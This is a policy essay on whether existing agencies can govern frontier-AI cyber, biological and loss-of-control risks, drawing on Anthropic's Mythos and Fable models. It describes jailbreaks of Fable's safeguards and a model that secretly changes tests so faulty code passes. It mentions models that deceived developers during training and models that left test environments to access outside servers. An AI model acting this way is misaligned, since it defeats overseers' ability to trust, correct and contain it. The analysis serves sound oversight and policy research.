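Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. In controlled tests, where researchers told the model to attack and gave it access to a vulnerable network, it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Epoch AI cites a test on a simulated network called Cooling Tower, in which Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and no other model ever completed it.

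An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. Epoch AI distinguishes these two skills, which much of the coverage conflated. It found a clear and large advance in writing exploits, but could not tell how much better the model was than its predecessors at finding flaws.

It is unclear how much of Mythos Preview's success at finding flaws comes from its ability and how much from the money spent on running it. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in free usage to its partners. Older models might also have found many of these flaws if someone had paid to run them on the same scale. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software, had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised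 four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

*The Myths of Mythos*, from the foreign-policy think tank CEPA, goes further. It argues that the major signals-intelligence agencies have probably had similar abilities for years, that Mythos mainly makes them cheaper, and that some of the alarm was a public relations effort to win favourable regulation. The point about intelligence agencies may well be true, but it doesn't settle how much risk Mythos adds. A criminal gang gains a lot if it can afford an ability that once required a state's budget. The suspicion about motives is fair, and Epoch's index does include figures that AI companies published about their own models, but it also includes the AI Security Institute's results, which point the same way.

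The model also benefited defenders. In *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Cisco's chief security officer, Anthony Grieco, told Insurance Journal that it could scan large amounts of code quickly and help experts discard false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype. If everyone had access to them, software makers would need to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

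### Who received access, and how financial authorities reacted

Anthropic itself decided who could use Mythos Preview. It chose eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It was in discussions with American officials, but it did not describe the decision as theirs. According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require it to withhold the model. Executives restricted access on their own judgement, and a competitor with a similar model could have judged differently.

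Ritchie objects that a regulator accountable to Parliament should have made the decision for Britain. The AI Security Institute was able to test the model, but the British government had no formal say in who received it, and the institute cannot compel a developer to do anything.

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders at the Treasury to make sure banks were taking precautions, Bloomberg reported in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (2026), the briefing was private and the chief executives of five systemically important banks attended. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television.

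In Britain, a group of financial institutions convened by the Bank of England declared on 22 April that the industry was "prepared". But on 15 May the FCA, which supervises the conduct of financial firms, warned in a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury that frontier models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost. They said that boards should understand the risk, and that firms should repair vulnerabilities more quickly and more often and keep track of outside software, including open-source code. The statement introduced no new expectations, but Baker McKenzie, in *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), interprets it as a signal of how the FCA will apply its existing rules.

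Sectoral regulation does this kind of work well, and here it didn't require power over Anthropic. The authorities knew which firms were exposed, could reach their chief executives within hours, and in Britain could point to existing rules on operational resilience.

It did require Anthropic's cooperation. The supervisors were responding to information the company had volunteered, and their authority over banks did not let them decide which banks received the model for defence. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, while most other banks had to prepare without the model. Much of the software at risk also has no supervisor. Volunteers maintain a good deal of open-source code, and the help they received in April included $4 million that Anthropic chose to donate.

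### The export order on Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Before the launch, Anthropic, government testers and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, but none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

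The Commerce Department's order came three days later. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Accounts of how serious this was differ sharply. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that, according to former White House AI adviser David Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon." A senior official told FOX Business that the company had responded recklessly (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

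Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter contained no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, this jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government could easily repeat them. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

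Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised officials earlier access to future models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. The department lifted the controls after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

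### Whether using a model is an export

The department had sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports, with immediate effect. Just Security explains that officials had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

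Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two authorities that the letter cited. The first is a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. But the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere, and the letter did not identify the military-intelligence use. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

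Neither says that using a model over the internet is an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

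The government would probably reply that a competitor with enough access could in effect copy part of the technology through distillation, which means training its own model on a very large number of another model's answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with compiled software, from which engineers can sometimes recover the source code. The rules don't treat giving compiled software to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make model access one.

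Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government had a plausible legal framework. Some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled information, for example if they explained how to develop restricted hacking tools. But he doubted that this could easily justify a ban on all foreign access. He also pointed out that export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software, which was why the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

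### Did existing powers work?

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that they did. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, it made sense to stop access first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. The results give this view some support. The government acted within three days of the release and dealt directly with the developer. In less than three weeks, it had obtained a better safeguard and a promise of earlier testing. A critic of new regulation could reasonably ask whether a model-level regulator would have done any of this faster.

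But an export control was poorly suited to a dispute about whether Fable's safeguards were adequate for any user. The order would have let an American criminal keep using the model, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. It also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem, and did nothing about Kimi K2.7.

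Rozenshtein also criticises the letter for setting no standards. Anthropic had no published test to pass and could not tell whether the government would treat a competitor's model the same way. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that by July the administration was considering an independent regulator, after technology executives complained that its interventions were ad hoc.

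Whether there is a legal gap in the United States therefore depends partly on whether using a model counts as an export, which is legally unresolved. If it does, the Commerce Department can already stop an American developer from serving foreign users, and in practice perhaps from serving anyone. That would be a serious problem for premise 5, at least as a claim about legal power. If it does not, the government obtained its result in June through an authority that it may not have. Part of the gap would also be the government's own choice, because the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule in May 2025 that would have placed model weights on the export control list.

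The events of April are harder to reconcile with the view that existing powers are enough. If Anthropic had decided to release Mythos Preview to everyone, the Commerce Department could have sent the same letter then, but only if it had learned in time what the model could do. The department knew because Anthropic had tested the model and told officials. Export law did not require the company to do either.

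## Help with biological weapons, a risk split among many agencies

Premise 4 covers two kinds of severe risk, those that cut across sectors and those that belong to none. For the first kind, advocates of a model-level regulator most often cite help with biological weapons. They fear that a general-purpose model could guide someone with little scientific training through work that used to need an expert. Governments regulated dangerous pathogens long before chatbots existed, so if existing agencies can handle any of the gravest AI risks, they should be able to handle this one.

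### Who can require what

Six kinds of public body share the work of preventing or responding to a biological attack. The last column of the table shows what each could require of a company because the company develops a general-purpose model.

| Function | United States | Britain | Power over a model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of dangerous pathogens | Health and agriculture departments | Home Office, police, Health and Safety Executive | None, unless the company keeps listed pathogens |
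| Screening of DNA orders | White House policy, with standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Government guidance (2024), voluntary | None, unless the company buys or sells synthetic DNA |
| Export control | Commerce Department | Department for Business and Trade | Can demand a licence to export controlled technology; in the US, unclear whether using a model counts |
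| Public health | Department of Health and Human Services | UK Health Security Agency | None |
| Criminal investigation | FBI | Police | Can obtain a suspect's records and pursue anyone who knowingly helps |
| Testing of AI models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | AI Security Institute | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |

American pathogen law applies to anyone who possesses, uses or transfers an organism or toxin on an official list. In its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for clearer authority from Congress to regulate DNA synthesis, under the two main pathogen statutes or something similar. If those statutes don't clearly cover a company that makes DNA, they are very unlikely to cover one that trains a language model.

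Criminal law comes closer to covering this risk. Federal law forbids developing a biological weapon. It also forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher knows the person means to use it. But an AI developer that sells the same service to millions of people rarely knows what any one of them intends. The FBI can obtain a suspect's conversations from the developer once it has grounds to investigate, but it has no power to make the developer test its model beforehand.

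Recent biosecurity policy has started to mention AI without changing this. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a July policy on risky biological research. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that the policy would hold "researchers, institutions and funders" accountable for evaluating and reporting such research, a list that does not include model developers.

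The two testing bodies know the most about the models but have the least power over them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a chemical and biological team that studies whether advanced models enable harm and shares its findings with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

The American government has demanded more in the past. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report the results of their safety tests, including tests for help with biological weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the courts never decided whether the act allowed the reporting requirement. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish and follow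 a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. But each developer writes its own plan, and the law does not let the state order changes to a model or block its release.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biosecurity specialists put much of their hope in screening by the companies that make DNA to order. These companies can compare a requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and can check who the customer is. Screening works against an attacker regardless of what advice the attacker has received or which AI model it came from.

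Nucleic acid screening was voluntary in the United States for most of its history. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from government guidance in 2010 to a requirement attached to federal research funding. Under that requirement, set out in a framework issued in April 2024, laboratories with federal life-science funding could buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes.

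The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the rules. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with a NIST-verified system, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be barred from more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

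This is a big improvement on asking suppliers to vouch for themselves, but the policy applies only where federal money is involved. Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals fall outside it, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and a later president could rewrite it. Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford, called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. His comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*.

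Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would make screening mandatory. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge them into a single act covering every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers, with the Commerce Department writing the rules and NIST testing the screening systems. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening, as did leaders of American companies that manufacture synthetic DNA. The AI companies have an interest in such a rule, which would cost them nothing. The manufacturers' support is better evidence that the idea is workable, because they would bear the cost.

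Even supporters of screening do not expect complete coverage soon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) restates the goals that the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sales also cross borders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that many foreign suppliers would adopt screening without a treaty if America made it a condition of selling there.

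### What the studies of uplift found

This is relevant to AI developers only if their models give an attacker real help. Researchers measure that help in uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) summarises two early studies that found little or no benefit from using a language model. In 2024 the research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and found no significant difference between their plans. The same year, OpenAI set written tasks for 50 experts and 50 students, gave half of the participants access to GPT-4, and found at most a mild benefit. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because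 the models were much weaker than today's and neither study tested laboratory work.

The best laboratory evidence comes from a trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

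Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence, though the AI group made more progress toward completing it. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single model.

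The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it appears from the headline figures. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to find a working laboratory and the materials, which the organisers supplied, and combine into one project the steps that participants practised separately.

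Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, went back through the trial participants' conversations and notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the models often gave wrong advice, including at a stage that needed only a computer. The models' mistakes may therefore have caused some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness at the bench. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

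The effect was already large on computer-based work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices who could use several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Human experts' scores were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them well.

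This study also had limits. Ten of the 57 participants did most of the written problems, everyone knew whether they had AI, and some had experience testing models. Answering questions about biology is also very different from doing laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot with people who had never worked in a laboratory, distinguishes gains in knowledge from gains in practical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, applies the same distinction to the two larger studies and concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

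The most recent published trial shows how hard these questions are to answer with small samples. Before releasing its model Beam, the American developer Reflection ran a trial to measure the model's marginal risk, in this case whether Beam would add to the risk already posed by Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It asked 20 novices to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's total. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Because every participant had a model, the trial also could not show how much either model helped beyond what novices could do with the internet alone.

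### What developers conclude about their own models

Developers now rate the danger higher than the laboratory trial suggests. In July 2025, OpenAI began applying its stricter biological safeguards to a product as a precaution, though it had no firm evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In Anthropic's early trials of Claude Opus 4 the same year, participants with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, though the groups were very small.

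Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses two thresholds. The company judges that the model has crossed the first, CB-1, and so could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judges, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2, at which a model would in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

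Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an exercise in which teams of specialists spent up to 16 hours working with the model on a research problem. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was a poor judge of which ideas were new. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents closely, agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed it.

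The trial and the system cards do not necessarily conflict. Active Site tested mid-2025 models with people who had to do the laboratory work themselves, while Anthropic assessed much newer models for people with some training and had reason to err on the side of caution. The evidence indicates that models give novices a lot of knowledge, had given them little measurable success in the laboratory by 2025, and have improved since. This makes the gap in the law worth examining, but it does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

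Anthropic also decides what the thresholds mean. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. Anthropic may have had good scientific reasons for the update, but no American or British biosecurity agency had to approve it.

### The objection that the hard steps lie elsewhere

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who doubt that these risks need a model-level regulator, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that information, much of which is already on the internet, was never the main obstacle to biological weapons. The difficult parts, they say, are obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work successfully and using the result to cause harm. They fault OpenAI's early study because it measured a few hours of research and left out whether AI could help someone get a laboratory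 and supplies.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model lacks the information to determine a user's intent. Most of the questions a would-be attacker needs to ask are ordinary biology questions that students and vaccine researchers ask every day, and a model that refused them all would be useless to science. They therefore want most defences placed outside the model, at the points where an attacker has to act in the physical world. Biosecurity agencies already work at many of those points.

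Anthropic's experience supports the second part of this argument. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. So for about two months its filters had mostly been stopping people with legitimate questions. Anthropic continued to block requests in dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons.

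The Active Site trial at first seemed to support the first part too. People using the best models of the day, with the classifiers switched off, still mostly failed. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, considers even DNA screening only one tool among many, and wants more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Those measures would also help against a natural pandemic, so they are worth funding even if AI adds very little risk.

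Two developments have weakened the objection. The first is the reanalysis of the trial, which attributed some of the failures to the models' advice rather than the participants' manual skill. The second is a paper by SecureBio scientists on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that critics lump together very different skills. Many people learn basic laboratory technique within weeks, in schools and community laboratories as well as universities, whereas the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. According to the paper, only that judgement is a serious barrier, and the simplest routes to misuse do not require it.

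SecureBio staff also took part in the reanalysis and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so these three pieces of evidence are less independent than they look. The claim about basic skills fits poorly with a trial in which nearly everyone failed after eight weeks. The claim would be stronger if many more people succeeded in a new trial with current models.

Automation could eventually lower the practical barrier in another way. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and stepped in when equipment failed, and the published work does not show that a novice could use it to do anything dangerous. For now, an attacker needs supplies and skilled help, so both remain good places for safeguards.

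### What only the developer can see or refuse

The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that safeguards outside the model have gaps, and that some warning signs appear only in how people use the model. A DNA supplier sees one order, and a pathogen regulator sees only the laboratories registered with it. If someone spends weeks asking a model how to make a weapon, only the company that runs the model has a record of the requests and can refuse them.

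Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this. They write that the developer of a closed model, which customers can use only through the developer's servers, can monitor queries and identify malicious users afterwards, and that this is much easier than building safety into the model itself. A hundred questions from one account may reveal a purpose that is unclear from a single question. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That rule would apply to many developers, so Narayanan and Kapoor are less opposed to regulating these companies than they first appear.

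Developers can also base access on who the user is, which partly avoids the difficulty of judging ambiguous questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for Mythos, which has looser biology safeguards than Fable. This resembles the customer checks that DNA suppliers will have to make, but NIST will set the suppliers' standards, whereas Anthropic sets its own and could drop them at any time.

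In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information from the models despite the safeguards of mid-2025. Defenders of the objection can take this as proof that refusals don't work. The result can equally be used to argue for outside testing, since a company that found the same thing in private would have no federal obligation to fix it.

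The reply's one serious weakness is that it does not apply to models whose weights are public. A regulator could act on the developer of such a model only before release, by requiring tests or blocking publication, and it would have no such power over a foreign company whose weights were already online. Safeguards at laboratories and DNA suppliers work against users of every model, which is the best reason to strengthen them first.

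### A missing power

Suppose a developer's tests show that its next model would help a novice make a biological weapon far more than anything available today, and the developer plans to release it with weak filters. No public-health or pathogen agency in the United States could stop the release. The FBI would have no suspect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could object if the developer had let it test the model. The Commerce Department might try another export order, on the same uncertain legal basis as in June. In Britain, the AI Security Institute might well identify the problem, but nobody in government clearly has the power to order the company to fix it.

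Better coordination among agencies would help with part of this problem. Someone might ask a model suspicious questions and later place a suspicious order for DNA, and neither might be alarming on its own. Once the new policy takes effect, screening systems will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. No comparable federal rule requires AI developers to report suspicious conversations. Agencies can share only the information they receive, so the remedy has to begin by requiring developers to report too.

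Companies can sometimes coordinate without a law. Google DeepMind has produced a proof of concept for marking AI-designed proteins so that DNA suppliers can recognise them. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents this as a way to strengthen screening. Marking would do nothing about developers that chose not to take part.

The case for a new agency is weaker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST, the same institute that will verify DNA screening systems. For DNA, the White House has attached penalties to NIST's standards, and bills in Congress would extend them to suppliers the policy now misses. The government can test AI models but has no comparable power to act on the results. Congress could close that gap by giving the Commerce Department authority to require tests, adequate safeguards and reports of serious misuse. Britain could do something similar for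 its AI Security Institute.

Premise 4 is therefore right that this risk is split among many agencies, but the split alone does not leave it without oversight. Several agencies oversee the physical steps, and Congress could strengthen that oversight through laws that don't mention AI. However, these agencies lack authority over the developer's choices about testing, safeguards and release. How much that matters depends on how much uplift AI models provide, which the best laboratory trial measured on models that are now more than a year old. Mandatory DNA screening would be worth having even if the uplift were zero, so there is no need to wait for a better estimate before requiring it.

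## Loss of control, a risk that belongs to no sector

Someone who wants a biological weapon has to order DNA, find a laboratory and handle pathogens, and some agency watches each of those steps, however imperfectly. If a developer lost control of one of its AI systems, there might be no such steps for an agency to watch. Premise 4's claim that some severe risks belong to no sector depends on this case.

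### What counts as loss of control

An AI system is out of control only if it acts against its operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. The second condition excludes most of what goes wrong with AI. The table gives four versions of an accident in which an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a code editor) deletes a software company's customer records.

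| Why the agent deleted the records | Kind of failure | Could people stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee with a grudge told it to | Misuse | Yes, by locking out the employee |
| It confused two databases | Ordinary malfunction | Yes, as soon as someone noticed |
| It misread an instruction a month ago, and nobody has checked its work since | Poor supervision by the deployer | Yes, whenever someone looked |
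| It was hiding an earlier mistake, and it regains access each time engineers remove it | Loss of control | Not reliably |

Poor supervision can be hard to distinguish from loss of control. A company that runs thousands of agents and checks them badly may be unable to stop one in time, even if no agent resists. Misalignment, where a model has aims or habits its developer did not intend, may cause loss of control. But engineers who can retrain a misaligned model or switch it off still control it.

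The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a stricter definition of loss of control. It reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The definition used here also covers cases where a company loses control of a system for a day and then regains it. A regulator would presumably want to know about those cases too.

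Several regulators can act on a risk that crosses sectors, even if each sees only part of it. But loss of control may begin during training, or while the developer's own staff are using a model, when there may be no customer, no product on the market and no activity that needs a licence.

### Why the point of use may be too late

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on how people use AI are the wrong tool for deception and misalignment, because a tendency to deceive would enter a model during training and its users could rarely detect it. A use-based law also has to name the risky uses in advance, which is hard when each new model can do more than the last. A model that misleads people could do so as easily when summarising a meeting as when assessing a loan, but no legislature would list meeting summaries as a high-risk use.

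This reasoning is more convincing about repairing a model than about limiting the damage it can do. A bank that lets its assistant read account records but not move money has restricted what a deceptive model can do, even if the bank does not know the model is deceptive. A banking supervisor can require such limits. Rules on how a model is used can therefore limit the harm from some misalignment without correcting it.

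Customers cannot contain a model, however, if its developer is the only user. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a misaligned model that its developer uses to build new models, update existing ones or monitor the company's own security. The misalignment could then spread to systems that were previously sound. This is one of their reasons for wanting to regulate the company.

In some experiments, models have tried to deceive their developers to avoid losing their original goals in training, but researchers disagree about whether models would do this outside a laboratory.

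### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a developer trains a powerful model and decides not to sell it. Thousands of copies write the company's software, including the programs that train and grade the model's successor. Training rewarded the model for code that passed tests, and it learned to sometimes change a test so that faulty code passes, without reporting the change. The tests it writes for its successor fail to catch the same behavior. The engineers see excellent scores and give the successor more of the work.

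Much of this is already normal practice. On 15 July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased one that it used internally and judged slightly better overall than Mythos 5. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, writes that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, in a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that this was ordinary business.

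In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that its own internal use of a model is more likely to cause a catastrophe than customers' use if the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts.

The example involves no medical device or bank, so neither the FDA nor the banking supervisor could inspect the model. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration can enter American workplaces, but its job is to protect employees from injury. The Securities and Exchange Commission has some power over a developer that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic has filed to do, but it can only punish the company for misleading investors about a risk, not for taking it.

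The Federal Trade Commission has a better claim. Section 6(b) of its founding statute lets the agency order a company to report on its conduct and practices, even if the agency doesn't suspect a violation. In January 2024 it sent such orders to OpenAI, Anthropic and three large technology companies that had invested in AI developers. Those orders concerned the companies' partnerships, but the Commission could use the same power to ask about an unreleased model. To make the developer change anything, the Commission would still have to prove a violation, which is difficult when the model has no consumers.

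California's law on catastrophic risk comes closer than any federal statute. It requires the largest developers to have plans that cover internal use, including the possibility that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report certain serious incidents. But the office cannot inspect the model, and each company writes its own plan. Calvin complains that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its voluntary policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defends this as necessary for flexibility.

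The European Union's AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate their models. However, according to the AI Act's preamble, the duties on general-purpose models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to providing a product or service to others or affect people's rights. The developer in the example would argue that it was exempt, but officials could reply that building the next commercial model is essential to a product.

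Several authorities could therefore learn about the model, and some could ask detailed questions, but no US authority has clear power to test it before something goes wrong and then require a fix. In this sense, internal deployment is a regulatory blind spot, though a little less so in California.

### Models that reached outside systems

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies reported that models under test had gained unauthorised access to the systems of organisations with no part in the tests. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* describes how two OpenAI models left their testing environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during tests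 built by an outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

These incidents probably do not amount to loss of control. In Anthropic's cases, the models acted on false information about where they were, and nothing suggests that staff tried to stop them and failed. In OpenAI's case, Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless that testing continued after the company detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). If OpenAI could have stopped the models and chose to carry on, that was poor supervision. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to the word "rogue" for this reason in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They want investigators to focus on how the company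 designed the environment and what its managers decided.

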